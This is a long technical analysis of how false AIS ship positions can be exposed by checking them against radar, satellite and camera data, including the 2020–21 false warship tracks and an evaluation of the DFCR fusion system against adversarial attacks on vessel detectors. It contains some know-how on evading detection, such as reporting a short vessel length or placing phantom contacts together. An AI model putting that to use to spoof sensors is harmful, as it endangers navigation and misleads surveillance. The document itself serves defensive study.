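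If the report and the radar target later become sufficiently different, the display splits them into two adjacent symbols, and the standard specifies that "No alarm should be raised." An alarm for every separation might be a nuisance in heavy traffic, where software often loses and regains matches for harmless reasons, but without one the officer has to notice the second symbol and work out which of the two marks the real ship.

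The crew can often change how far apart a report and a contact must be to count as separate ships. On at least one commercial radar, the operator sets fixed limits on the differences in position, speed and course, and these limits don't adjust for the expected error. The position limit can be set as high as just under a nautical mile. At that limit, a report drifting away from its radar target at half a metre per second would stay matched to it for about an hour, if the other limits allowed it.

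Crews don't always act on visible discrepancies. Bhatti and Humphreys describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995 after the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off its route while the map on the radar display kept showing it on course. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. The displayed position had been reliable for so long that they still trusted it after a lookout reported blue and white water ahead.

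## When a missing radar or camera contact shows that a report is false

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* ignored the absence of a buoy that should have been in sight. An AIS report creates a similar expectation. If a 300-metre tanker reports a position ten kilometres from a working radar, the radar should have a contact there, and empty water is a reason to think that the report is false. The inference rests on four premises:

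- The sensor covered the reported position at the time of the report.
- A ship of the reported kind would have produced a contact.
- The software would have associated that contact with the report.
- Nothing hid the ship, whether by accident or because someone suppressed its return.

If all four hold, no such ship was at the reported position. The ship may be a phantom, or it may be sailing somewhere else while reporting the wrong position. Wrong positions aren't always deliberate. Raymaker and colleagues had to allow for persistent receiver errors, which give wrong positions for a single ship that isn't spoofing.

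### Four hard cases

A headland blocks a wedge of the circle that operators often draw to show a radar's coverage. Suppose a ferry travelling at 12 knots follows the coast behind a headland for five nautical miles. The radar has no contact for 25 minutes, but AIS reports may keep arriving, because VHF radio waves are much longer than radar waves and bend further around obstacles, or because another AIS station has a clear view of the ferry. On the screen, the ferry looks the same as a phantom ship. Software can avoid flagging it as false by using a terrain map and the reported ship's height to calculate where the radar could detect it, and ignoring missing contacts everywhere else.

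Radar may miss a fibreglass boat in a rough sea, even well within coverage, because the boat's weak echo is lost among those of the waves. Satellite radar has the same difficulty. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) matched ships in Sentinel-1 radar images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS. They explain that a metal boat smaller than the images' 20-metre resolution can still show up where a wooden or fibreglass one doesn't. Wind and waves affect detection most for vessels under 25 metres, and a ship lying side-on to the radar returns more energy than one lying end-on. A missing contact is therefore weak evidence against a report from a small boat. Because the sender supplies the length in an AIS message, someone inventing a phantom ship can make it harder to disprove by reporting a short length.

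Satellite images are seldom taken at the same time as AIS reports are sent. A ship at 12 knots moves 3.7 kilometres in ten minutes, so if its course is unknown, it could be anywhere in a circle of 43 square kilometres. This hardly matters on an empty ocean, but in crowded water another ship may lie inside the circle, and the software may match it to the false report. The densest fishing area that Paolo and colleagues mapped, off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, had about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. At that density, the circle would contain 1.7 vessels on average after a ten-minute gap and 0.07 after a two-minute gap.

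Some methods move each AIS position along a straight line to the time of the image. Mdakane, Sibolla and Haupt did this in *Maritime Domain Awareness in South Africa* for ships between Durban and Richards Bay, then matched ships that fell within a buffer zone. Paolo and colleagues instead used maps of where ships tend to be a given number of minutes before or after a report. They built the maps from about 10 billion AIS positions, with separate maps for different speeds and classes of vessel. They scored each possible match by multiplying the probability of finding the ship at that spot, the likelihood that the radar would detect it, and a factor for how well its AIS length agreed with its length in the image.

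They set the minimum score to produce 17 million matches, their estimate of how many ships with AIS should have been detected. This is a reasonable way to count ships, but it assumes that the reports are true. An analyst looking for false reports would need a higher minimum, because with this one, some of them would probably be matched to detected ships.

Fog hides every ship beyond a certain distance from a camera. A camera that takes ten pictures a second can therefore miss a ship 600 times a minute, all for the same reason. Software that treated those misses as 600 independent pieces of evidence would conclude that the report of a real ship was almost certainly false. Operators can check for this using an object whose position they know, such as a buoy. If the camera can pick out the buoy, and the buoy is further away than the reported ship and in nearly the same direction, fog isn't hiding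 the ship. If the camera can't pick out anything at that distance, the software should ignore the misses.

### How much a miss is worth

None of the premises is ever certain, so a miss only changes the probability that a report is false. Suppose that one report in 1,000 is false, and that a coastal radar detects 95% of real ships on each look, meaning each chance to detect a ship. A phantom ship goes unmatched in 98% of looks, and in the other 2% an unrelated contact lies inside its gate. The gate calculated earlier for a ship 5 kilometres from the radar covers about 0.04 square kilometres, so 2% corresponds to one stray contact for every two square kilometres of water.

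Of 100,000 reports, 100 are false and 99,900 are true. On a single look, 98 of the false reports and 4,995 of the true ones have no matching contact, so the probability that an unmatched report is false is 98 in 5,093, or about 2%. After three looks, if the misses are independent, 94 of the false reports and only 12 or 13 of the true ones have gone unmatched every time. The probability that a report unmatched on all three looks is false is about 88%.

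The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each miss multiplies the odds of a false report by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6. The odds start at 1 to 999 and reach about 7.5 to 1 after three misses.

The 88% figure assumes that the radar's misses are independent, so that a 95% detection rate means it misses each ship at random on one look in 20. If the radar instead always misses the same 5% of ships, a second and third miss add no information, and the probability that the report is false stays at about 2%. Real radars fall somewhere between. Suppose that something, such as a headland missing from the terrain map, persistently hides 1% of real ships, and that the radar misses the others at random 5% of the time. Three misses then leave about 1,011 true reports and 94 false ones unmatched, so the probability is only about 9%. More looks from the same radar don't help. After ten misses the probability is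 about 8%, because the hidden ships are still unmatched, while a few false reports have matched a radar contact by chance.

A sensor with different blind spots helps. If a second radar on another hill also persistently misses 1% of ships, but for unrelated reasons, three misses from each radar raise the probability that the report is false to about 90%.

Operators can estimate the share of hidden ships from their own records. If misses were independent, a real ship would go undetected three times in a row about once in 8,000 tries. If 1% of ships are hidden, this would happen about once in 100 tries, a difference that should be obvious in ordinary traffic. Spacing out the looks also helps, because a wave that hides a small boat on one sweep may still be hiding it 2.5 seconds later, when the antenna comes round again.

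The probability that a report is false also depends on how common false reports are in the area. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a preliminary analysis of AIS positions, found recurring patterns consistent with large-scale GNSS spoofing in the Baltic near Kaliningrad and St Petersburg, around Murmansk, in the Black Sea and in the eastern Mediterranean. If one report in 20 is false in one of these areas, a single miss by the radar whose misses are independent raises the probability to about 51%. Three misses raise it to 83%, even if 1% of real ships are persistently hidden.

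### Searching the raw radar data at the reported position

Echoes too weak to pass the detection threshold are still in the radar data, and an analyst can look for them at the reported position.

The threshold has to be strict because the software applies it to every cell in the image. A Sentinel-1 image covering 250 by 200 kilometres contains about 125 million cells of 20 by 20 metres. If noise crosses the threshold in one cell in a million, the image will contain about 125 false contacts. At one cell in 100, it would contain 1.25 million. An analyst checking only one cell, however, can accept a 1% chance of mistaking noise for a ship.

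Manzoni Vieira, Vincent and colleagues, in *Ship Detection Using SAR and AIS Raw Data for Maritime Surveillance*, give formulas that can be used to calculate the benefit of a looser detection threshold. In their example of a small ship, the echo after processing is about 7.6 times as strong as the noise. With radar alone, a threshold that noise exceeds in one cell in a million would detect this ship about 10% of the time, and one that noise exceeds in one cell in 100 would detect it about 84% of the time. A missing radar contact therefore multiplies the odds that the report is false by only 1.1 at the strict threshold, but by about 6 at the looser one.

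Most of this gain is lost if the ship's position at the time of the image is uncertain. A search area 400 metres square contains 400 cells, so the false-alarm rate per cell has to be about one in 10,000 to keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the area near 4%. The radar would then detect the same ship about 40% of the time, and a miss would multiply the odds that the report is false by 1.6.

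Manzoni Vieira and colleagues also added the AIS radio signal to the test, considering a satellite that records both the radar echoes and the raw radio signal. For any trial position, software can predict some of the bits in an AIS message sent from there, including the latitude and longitude. It measures how strongly the recorded signal matches those bits, relative to the noise, and adds the result to the same measure for the radar echo. At a detection probability of 90%, their curves show a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for the combined test and about one in 100 for radar alone. The combined test performs as well as radar alone does on a ship whose echo is 4.3 decibels stronger, or about 2.7 times as powerful.

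These theoretical curves assume that the software already knows details such as the ship's speed, and that any ship present appears in both signals, with no false or missing AIS data. The second assumption makes the combined test unsuitable for checking reports. With the values in the paper, a phantom ship with a normal AIS signal and no radar echo would pass the one-in-a-million threshold about half the time.

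The doctoral thesis *Fusion de Données AIS et Radar pour la Surveillance Maritime* (Manzoni Vieira, 2017) describes a method for checking AIS reports against raw radar data. The method moves each decoded AIS position to the time of the radar data and tests the raw data there for an echo. If there is none, it classes the report as wrong, deliberately or not. It then removes the echoes of the confirmed ships and searches the remaining data for ships without AIS. If a ship reports a false position, the method should therefore find no echo there and an unmatched echo at the ship's true position. One weakness is that the method assumes all the other reports are true while it tests each one, which may not hold if someone has placed several phantom ships close together.

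In the thesis's simulations, conventional detection got worse as the number of ships increased, because strong echoes spill into neighbouring cells. Removing the echoes of known ships reduced this effect. The simulated scene held about 30 or 70 ships in a square 130 metres across, which is too small for that many real ships, so the result shows how the method handles interference but not how it would perform in a port.

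### How often satellites miss a real ship

Paolo and colleagues took ships that had sent an AIS position within two minutes of a satellite image and counted how many appeared in it. The radar images showed more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The rate fell steeply below 25 metres, and the researchers had adjusted their detector to find 60% of vessels between 15 and 20 metres. Any false report would have counted as a miss, but this would barely change the rates if false reports are rare.

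The table uses these rates with the earlier assumptions that one report in 1,000 is false and that a phantom goes unmatched 98% of the time. It treats the misses as independent.

| Reported length | Chance of detection in one image | One miss multiplies the odds by | Probability that the report is false after one miss | After three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 metres | 95% | 19.6 | 1.9% | 88% |
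| 25 to 50 metres | 80% | 4.9 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 15 to 20 metres | 60% | 2.5 | 0.2% | 1.5% |

For large ships, a small change in the detection rate greatly changes the result. Elsewhere in the paper, Paolo and colleagues give a more cautious figure of over 90% for vessels of 50 metres or more. At exactly 90%, the probability that the report is false after three misses falls from 88% to 49%. Three images of the same ship at the same place are rare. Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its path every 12 days, so a pair gives an image about every six days, or more often where the paths overlap. A watcher therefore usually has one image per report and needs other grounds for suspicion.

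The detection rate was lower for ships within a kilometre of each other, because the detector compares each bright spot with the surrounding water, and a neighbouring ship makes that background brighter. The published contacts also omit some real ships, because Paolo and colleagues excluded everything within a kilometre of the shore. When they removed fixed structures such as oil platforms, they also removed ships that had been at anchor for a long time. Someone who checked an anchored tanker's report against this list, without looking at the image, might wrongly conclude that the report was false.

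Optical images now reveal smaller boats. *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring*, from Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing vessels, describes a detector for 10-metre Sentinel-2 images that finds about three times as many vessels as the 2024 paper did, some of them less than 10 metres long. Several Global Fishing Watch staff also worked on the 2024 paper. According to its *Message from the CEO*, the nonprofit added these detections to its public map in July 2025 and has since processed a year of sharper coastal images from the company Planet, which show fishing vessels as short as 5 metres. These are only the smallest sizes detected, and calculating the odds requires the share of boats of each size that the detector finds. The sharper images also cover much less of the sea.

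In *Multi-Source Remote Sensing for Maritime Security* (July 2026), Chiappini, Galdelli and colleagues trained several versions of a neural network to detect small coastal boats in Sentinel-2 and Planet images of two stretches of Italy's Adriatic coast. The most balanced version found 84.6% of the vessels that people had marked in the images, and 81.3% of its detections were vessels. At that detection rate, finding no vessel at a reported position would multiply the odds that the report is false by about 6.

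The real figure is probably lower, because the images came from cloudless summer days and a boat too small or faint for people to mark didn't count as a miss. Paolo and colleagues avoided the second problem by using AIS to establish which ships should have been visible. The Adriatic annotators marked 1,203 vessels in the Planet images and 513 in the coarser Sentinel-2 images, but the counts varied so much between months and places that the ratio is only a rough guide to how many vessels the Sentinel-2 images miss.

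### The false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021

On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish Navy ships south of Karlskrona, apparently on manoeuvres. The navy said the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how its analyst Bjorn Bergman found a pattern in those AIS messages and searched a worldwide database for it. He found nearly 100 ships, almost all of them naval, with suspect tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. The tracks looked ordinary on a map, and Bergman said in an interview published by KENW (2021) that someone seemed to have "gone to quite a bit of effort" to make them plausible.

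Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these ships, from seven countries, with Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images taken at matching times. None of the images showed a ship where a suspect track placed one. He also checked the same ships at times when their AIS messages looked normal, and every time the image showed a vessel at the reported position. This second comparison rules out the possibility that warships of these types are hard to detect from space, or that he matched the images to the wrong times, because ships would then have been missing from the images for the normal tracks too.

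The AIS track of the American survey ship USNS *Bruce C. Heezen*, which is 100 metres long, crossed the North Sea on 18 September 2020. A Sentinel-1 radar image from that time shows no ship at its reported position, but it does show two Norwegian trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long. Since the radar detected these much smaller vessels, it should have detected the *Heezen* too. The false track entered the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later the ship sent an apparently genuine position off Virginia, which it couldn't have reached from the Baltic in that time.

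The pattern in the messages was also evidence, so the case didn't depend on the images alone. If a track with the pattern had an even chance of being false before anyone looked at an image, one image that failed to show the reported ship, if it was over 50 metres long, would raise the probability to about 95%. If the starting probability were one in 1,000, the same image would raise it to only 2%. The suspect positions had also reached the database only through receivers on land, never through satellites. One of them, near Kiel in Germany, came from a receiver in Gdynia, Poland, more than 300 miles away and far beyond normal range.

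Most of the nearly 100 cases remain unconfirmed, and for many of them no image coincided with the track. On 26 November 2020, a track of the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* went four nautical miles into Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad, but it was too short for any satellite to pass over in time. Global Fishing Watch doubted the track because it had the same pattern as the other cases and because a real incursion would probably have made the news. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they are not evidence from a missing radar or camera contact. Satellites that pass every few days will usually miss a false track that lasts an hour, while a shore radar in range would scan the reported position hundreds of times.

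### Why a contact without a report proves less

Contacts with no matching AIS report are common and usually innocent. Paolo and colleagues detected an average of about 63,300 vessels at any given moment from 2017 to 2021, and about 30,000 of them, or 47%, did not appear in public AIS data. The share was 72–76% for industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% for transport and energy vessels. The true overall share is probably higher, because these figures leave out most boats under 15 metres, which are less likely to carry AIS.

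Many of these vessels are not required to carry AIS, and a ship that does carry it may be missing from the data for innocent reasons. Paolo and colleagues found that most of the transport and energy vessels missing from AIS data in Asia were in areas with poor satellite reception, and they note that governments can restrict data from receivers on land.

The contact may not be a ship. Rocks and icebergs can look like ships, and a large ship can produce a fainter "ghost" of itself a few kilometres away in a Sentinel-1 image. Paolo and colleagues removed about 120,000 probable ghosts from 23.1 million detections.

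A missing radar or camera contact can be much stronger evidence that a report is false than a missing AIS report is that a ship is hiding. If 47% of vessels have no report for innocent reasons, a missing report multiplies the odds that a ship is hiding by no more than about 2. The limit is about 1.4 for fishing vessels and between 3 and 5 for transport and energy vessels. For a ship over 50 metres, a missing contact multiplies the odds that its report is false by nearly 20, because a real ship that large rarely goes undetected.

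A contact with no AIS report is much more informative when an AIS report elsewhere has no matching contact. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence, from satellite images and AIS data, that four tankers broadcast false positions in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to hide their visits to Russian ports. If a 250-metre tanker is missing from its reported position and an unreported ship of about the same length is in a port the tanker could have reached, each mismatch makes an innocent explanation of the other less likely. Investigators can use the match in length to choose which ship to photograph, but it isn't proof, since many tankers are built to similar dimensions.

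## Systems that combine the checks, and how they performed

An analyst with a satellite image can take days to weigh a mismatch between reports and contacts, but an operator steering an uncrewed boat from shore has seconds and needs software to do it. Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), a University of Plymouth method, compares AIS, radar and camera contacts and raises or lowers each contact's confidence score. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested DFCR against several kinds of attack, using recordings that the uncrewed boat *Bauza* made off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024.

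DFCR shows the operator the adjusted score and turns the box around a contact green when other sensors have confirmed it. It doesn't block any contact, so the operator or another program decides what to do about a low score.

### From the screen to a list of contacts

The system combines the camera picture and the boat's navigation display, which shows radar echoes and AIS symbols, into one image. Three detectors search that image, one for AIS symbols, one for radar echoes and one for vessels in the camera picture. Because all three rely on the same image, they share a weakness. Each detector uses the smallest version of YOLOv8, an open-source neural network, which Walter and colleagues trained further on images from the *Bauza* that they labelled by hand. The detectors ignore objects with confidence scores below 0.3.

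An AIS contact's score measures how clearly the network recognises an AIS symbol on the display. A phantom ship's symbol looks exactly like a real one, so any suspicion has to come from comparing the sensors. When Walter and colleagues added one spoofed AIS or radar signal to a scene, the detectors alone gave that signal a median score of 0.74.

### Three checks: presence, position and size

The presence check looks for a matching contact in the other sensors where one is expected. For example, an AIS report within radar range should have a radar echo, and so should a vessel that looks large in the camera picture.

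The position check tests whether the matching contacts lie close enough together. AIS and radar contacts are simple to compare because both appear on the same display, seen from above. To compare them with the camera, DFCR uses a homography, a 3×3 matrix that converts points on one flat surface (here, the sea) into points on another (the camera image). Multiplying the matrix by a contact's position, written as (x, y, 1), gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third gives the column and row where the contact should appear in the image.

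Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels is 3 metres above a flat sea and points at the horizon. A ship y metres ahead and x metres to the right appears 2,000·x/y pixels right of centre and 2,000·3/y pixels below the horizon. A ship 500 metres ahead and 100 metres to the right therefore appears 400 pixels right of centre and 12 pixels below the horizon. At twice the distance on the same bearing, it would still appear 400 pixels right of centre, but only 6 pixels below the horizon.

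When a small boat pitches by a fifth of a degree, everything in this camera's image moves up or down by 7 pixels, enough to make a ship 500 metres ahead seem 1,200 metres ahead. The camera is therefore good for checking a contact's bearing but poor for checking its distance, which only radar can check well. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is prone to errors, and they put a two-dimensional bell curve around each contact so that confidence in a match falls gradually as the gap grows. This works like the gate, but without the separate error estimates for range and bearing that a radar gate can use.

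The size check compares the length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo, using a support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier. For each matched pair, the SVM calculates w·D + b, where D is the pair's features and the weights w and constant b are learned from examples. The pair is classed as plausible if the result is positive and anomalous if it is negative. Training sets the boundary to leave the widest margin between the two groups, and a setting called C controls the penalty for examples that fall on the wrong side.

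With weights invented for illustration, the classifier's score could be echo length + 40 − 0.4 × AIS length, in metres. A 250-metre tanker with a 230-metre echo scores 170, and a 20-metre boat with a 30-metre echo scores 62, so both pass. An AIS report of a 250-metre tanker matched to a 30-metre echo scores −30, so the classifier marks the pair as anomalous.

### What the size check adds

Walter and colleagues added the size check because a false AIS report placed over a small real object, such as a buoy, could fool a basic fusion system that lacked it. They found this weakness by attacking the system using the checklist in Walter, Barrett and Tam (2024), *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, which is a guide to finding a system's weaknesses by deliberately attacking it.

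In their example, the AIS report describes an oil tanker, but the radar echo comes from a buoy. The presence check passes because there is a radar contact to match the report, and the position check passes because the two are in the same place. Only the size check can detect the mismatch, since a tanker should return a far larger echo than a buoy.

How well this works depends on distance. A radar draws even a very small object as an arc about as wide as its beam, so with a beam 2 degrees wide, a buoy appears about 35 metres across at 1 kilometre and 175 metres across at 5 kilometres. A buoy that is obviously too small to be a tanker at close range could pass for one at longer range, unless the classifier also uses the strength of the echo or allows for range. Walter and colleagues did not report the classifier's error rate at any distance or a separate measurement for the buoy case, so the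 only evidence for this check is the argument for it and the weakness they found in the simpler system.

### How the score changes

After each check, DFCR adds a fixed amount to the contact's confidence score if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. The developer chooses the amount for each check. Scores stay between 0 and 1, so anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below 0 becomes 0. In symbols, the score after check k is

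C⁽ᵏ⁾ = C⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + δ⁽ᵏ⁾·s⁽ᵏ⁾,

where δ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the size of the step and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail.

Walter and colleagues give 0.3 as an example step. If a contact starts at 0.74 and every step is 0.3, failing all three checks would take it to −0.16, which is set to 0. Passing all three would take it to 1.64, which is set to 1.

The paper gives this rule in two forms that can produce different answers. The algorithm limits the score to the range from 0 to 1 after every check, while the closed formula limits it only once, after adding all three steps. If the contact starts at 0.74, passes the presence check and fails the other two, the algorithm raises the score to 1.04, cuts it to 1, and then lowers it to 0.70 and 0.40. The closed formula gives 0.74 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 0.44.

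| Presence, position, size | Algorithm | Closed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass, pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pass, pass, fail | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Pass, fail, fail | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Fail, fail, fail | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row shows the buoy posing as a tanker. With equal steps, the closed formula gives it full confidence even though it failed the size check, while the algorithm gives it 0.70, only slightly below its initial 0.74. To bring its confidence below 0.3, the size check would need a step of more than 0.70 in the algorithm or 1.04 in the closed formula. Walter and colleagues write that DFCR penalises some kinds of behaviour more than others, but they don't list the steps apart from the 0.3 example.

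The first two checks test nearly the same thing. An AIS report at the position of a radar echo passes the presence check and, almost by definition, the position check, so one coincidence raises confidence twice. A consistent forgery gains confidence in the same way.

Fixed steps also ignore how strong the evidence from a missing contact is. Suppose 0.74 were the probability that a contact is genuine, or odds of about 2.8 to 1. Using the multipliers calculated earlier for missing contacts, a miss by a sensor that detects 95% of ships of the contact's size would cut the probability to about 13%. If the sensor detected only 60% of them, a miss would cut it to about 54%. With a step of 0.3, DFCR gives 0.44 in both cases.

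The formula also has no value for a check the system couldn't carry out. If a headland hides the reported position from the radar, the presence check provides no evidence either way, and s should be 0. The working system may handle this better than the formula, because Walter and colleagues show an unconfirmed AIS contact whose score stayed close to the detector's original one.

### The four experiments

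The experiments compared DFCR with the same detectors working alone. Walter and colleagues measured mean squared error, where lower is better. This is the average squared difference between a contact's score and the correct answer, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

The table gives these errors along with the mean scores, which follow from the mean absolute errors in the paper.

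| Test | Correct score | Mean score, detectors alone | Mean score, DFCR | Squared error, detectors alone | Squared error, DFCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.171 | 0.121 |
| Altered AIS and radar pixels | 0 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.499 | 0.323 |
| Patches in the camera picture | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.254 | 0.000 |
| One spoofed signal | 0 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.513 | 0.000 |
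| Three spoofed signals | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.645 | 0.514 |
| Five spoofed signals | 0 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.622 | 0.444 |

#### Normal conditions

The first experiment used 300 screenshots with no attack. DFCR reduced the squared error by about 30%, because it raised the scores of contacts that another sensor confirmed. This is a modest result, since every contact was genuine and any rule that raised all the scores would also have reduced the error.

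DFCR raised the average score but also made the scores more spread out. The standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.169 with the detectors alone to 0.242 with DFCR, and the range rose from 0.62 to 0.77. A range of 0.77 means that at least one real contact had an error of 0.77 or more, and so a score of 0.23 or less, which is below the level at which the detectors would report an object at all.

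#### Altered pixels

In the second experiment, a search program altered pixels until the detectors reported AIS and radar contacts that did not exist. The program needed access only to the detectors' scores. Across 100 scenes, DFCR reduced the squared error by 35%, from 0.499 to 0.323, but false contacts still scored 0.54 on average.

JPEG compression, a simple defence, did better. It discards fine detail, including much of the alteration, and cut the squared error to 0.195. Adding random noise had almost no effect, at 0.499. The JPEG results varied more from scene to scene, with a standard deviation of 0.30 against 0.19 for DFCR. Walter and colleagues also argue that compression can erase distant boats, which occupy few pixels, and that attackers can design alterations that survive it. These are good reasons not to rely on JPEG alone, but the experiment on normal conditions didn't include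 compressed images, so the effect on real contacts is unmeasured. Walter and colleagues suggest combining DFCR with existing defences, which seems sensible because compression acts on the image and the checks act on the contacts afterwards.

#### Patches in the camera picture

The third experiment attacked only the camera's detector, this time with full access to it, using patches that made it report vessels in empty water. DFCR gave every false vessel a score of exactly 0. Adversarial training, the usual defence, adds examples of the attack to the training images. With 197 patched images, about a tenth of the training set, it reduced the squared error only from 0.254 to 0.199.

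Walter and colleagues attribute DFCR's success largely to the lack of any AIS or radar contact matching the false vessel. This is the strongest case for comparing sensors, because the attacker completely controlled the camera's detector and still failed. However, a real kayak that the camera can see and the radar can't would produce the same evidence. The system shouldn't penalise the kayak if it correctly classifies it as too small to expect on radar, but the patch experiment didn't test this.

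#### Spoofed AIS and radar signals

In their fourth experiment, the one most relevant to AIS spoofing, Walter and colleagues added one, three or five false AIS and radar signals to each scene, with 100 scenes for each number. They compared DFCR only with the undefended detectors, because compression and adversarial training cannot help when the detector has correctly read a false symbol.

With one false signal, DFCR reduced every score to 0. The "up to 100% reduction" for spoofing in the paper's abstract comes from this case. With three false signals the squared error fell by 20%, and with five it fell by 29%.

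Walter and colleagues explain that more spoofed contacts give DFCR more information to verify, so its defence improves. The squared error drops from 0.514 to 0.444 between three signals and five, as this predicts, but it rises from 0.000 to 0.514 between one signal and three, a much larger change in the opposite direction.

A more likely explanation is that false signals confirmed one another. A single false AIS report has no false echo to match it, but with three false signals in the scene, a false report and a false echo may land close together, and DFCR then raises both scores. The scores support this explanation. In the single-signal test, the penalties reduced every contact's score to 0, including at least one that had started above 0.70. In the three-signal scenes, the detectors alone gave the false contacts a median score of 0.84. If the penalties were the same in both tests, a typical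 false contact that failed every check would have ended at 0.14 or less. The average final score was 0.69, so most of the false contacts must have passed at least one check.

This would also explain the result with altered pixels, where the search program created false AIS and false radar contacts at the same time. DFCR did best in the two tests where the attacker was limited to one false contact or one kind of sensor.

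### Where would an operator set the alarm?

To use the score on watch, an operator needs a threshold below which to distrust a contact. The right threshold depends on what share of false contacts and what share of real ones fall below it. Walter and colleagues didn't choose a threshold or report these shares.

Real contacts had a median DFCR score of 0.78 in normal conditions, and false contacts had a median of 0.77 in the three-signal scenes. An operator who distrusted every contact scoring below 0.78 would have caught a little more than half of those false contacts, but would also have distrusted about half of the real ones in normal conditions. The detectors alone did worse, with a median of 0.70 for real contacts and 0.84 for false ones. Judging by these medians, DFCR nearly removed that difference, but its scores were still little use for telling real contacts from false ones.

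The results are much better for a single false signal, because every false contact scored 0 and a threshold just above 0 would catch them all. The remaining question is how many real contacts also score at or near 0. d'Afflisio's simulations, described earlier, fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% and then measured accuracy. The same approach would work here, with a test that mixes real and false contacts in the same scenes, sets the threshold so that 1% of the real ones are wrongly flagged, and counts the false ones caught.

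The real contacts in such a test should include many ships without AIS. A system built on confirmation is most likely to doubt these ships, but Walter and colleagues didn't report separate results for them. Some are small boats that the camera can see but whose radar echoes are too weak to detect. If DFCR subtracts 0.3 for each of the three checks, a boat that starts at 0.74 ends at 0 and can't be distinguished from a patch.

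A low score therefore means something different for an AIS report than for a camera contact. An AIS report of a 300-metre tanker with no radar echo is suspect, but a vessel should still keep well clear of an unconfirmed small boat seen on camera, because ignoring a real one could cause a collision. Displaying both as low confidence could lead an operator or a steering program to treat them the same way.

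### Attacks and conditions that the experiments left out

All the attacks tried to create ships that weren't there. None tried to hide a real ship, although Walter and colleagues think their method could help against patches that do so. Hiding a ship from the camera might even lower the score of its true radar echo, because the camera wouldn't confirm it. The experiments also didn't include displaced reports, in which a real ship gives a position a few hundred metres from its own echo. Katsilieris and colleagues designed their test to catch this deception. With a gradual bell curve around each contact, a small displacement may count as a good match.

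The experiments tested the three checks only together. A rule that rejected any AIS report without a radar contact would also have scored 0 for a single false AIS report, so the fourth experiment can't show how much the position and size checks added. Repeating the tests with one check removed at a time would show how much each contributes.

The tests used recorded scenes with false radar signals added to the pictures. Walter and colleagues also ran demonstrations at sea, but the figures come from the controlled tests, and results at sea may differ. Most of the same team had tried attacks on real vessels and found that the effects varied from those in the laboratory (Walter, Barrett and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial AI testcases for maritime autonomous systems*). All the images came from one boat in one stretch of water. Another ship would have a different camera height and radar display,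 so its operators would probably need to recalculate the mapping and retrain the detectors.

Processing speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. DFCR took 0.28 seconds per image on average, about three times as long as the detectors alone, on a laptop-class processor with a graphics card. A ship at 12 knots moves less than 2 metres in that time, and a typical radar sweep takes far longer. Walter and colleagues note that an attacker could slow the system by flooding the screen with contacts, but they leave that attack for future work.

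### Systems that check own ship's instruments

DFCR needs own ship's position and heading to be correct, because they determine where each AIS report appears on the display relative to the radar echoes. Other researchers have applied the same cross-checking principle to the instruments that supply position and heading.

Vasan, Hammoudeh and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-attacks*, check GPS against an inertial navigation system, sonar and depth measurements. An inertial system calculates position from the ship's own accelerations and rotations, so it needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. Kalman filters estimate the ship's state, and consistency checks then test both the sensor data and the control decisions based on that data. They considered attacks including GPS spoofing, corrupted inertial data, sonar manipulation and interference with the autopilot.

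In tests that used only simulated attacks, this defence cut the error by more than 99% in most subsystems. That figure isn't comparable with DFCR's percentages because it measures how much navigational accuracy the defence restored, while DFCR's measure how confident a system was in contacts that didn't exist. The tests involved no AIS, radar or camera contacts, so they don't show whether the defence could detect another ship reporting a false position. Vasan and colleagues have released their dataset and code, which would let others test the defence on attacks it wasn't designed for.

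Dagdilelis, in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, tests a detector under more realistic conditions, using data logged during sea trials with simulated spoofing added. Like the detector that Katsilieris and colleagues built for AIS and radar, it is a generalised likelihood ratio test. One version assumes that sensor errors follow a bell curve. Another learns their distribution from the recorded data by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each past error and adds the bumps together. This second version helps when large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, because a detector that assumed a bell curve would then raise too many false alarms. Dagdilelis proposes combining the two versions and compares the combination with each one alone. The combined test detected departures from normal behaviour during the simulated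 attacks, and it works with any kind of position sensor.

*Increasing the resilience of MASS remote pilots situational awareness* (2025) describes a system for remotely operated ships in which pairs of cameras on land estimate a ship's track and software compares it with the track from the ship's satellite compass. The comparison uses intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true position, instead of probabilities. If the camera's range and the compass's range don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong. This avoids having to assume a shape for the errors, but a cautious designer will choose wide ranges, and any false position inside them will pass. The researchers tested the method by artificially degrading the ship's measurements. Its advantage over a check aboard the ship is that the cameras stand at known positions and don't use the ship's instruments.

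### DarkVesselNet

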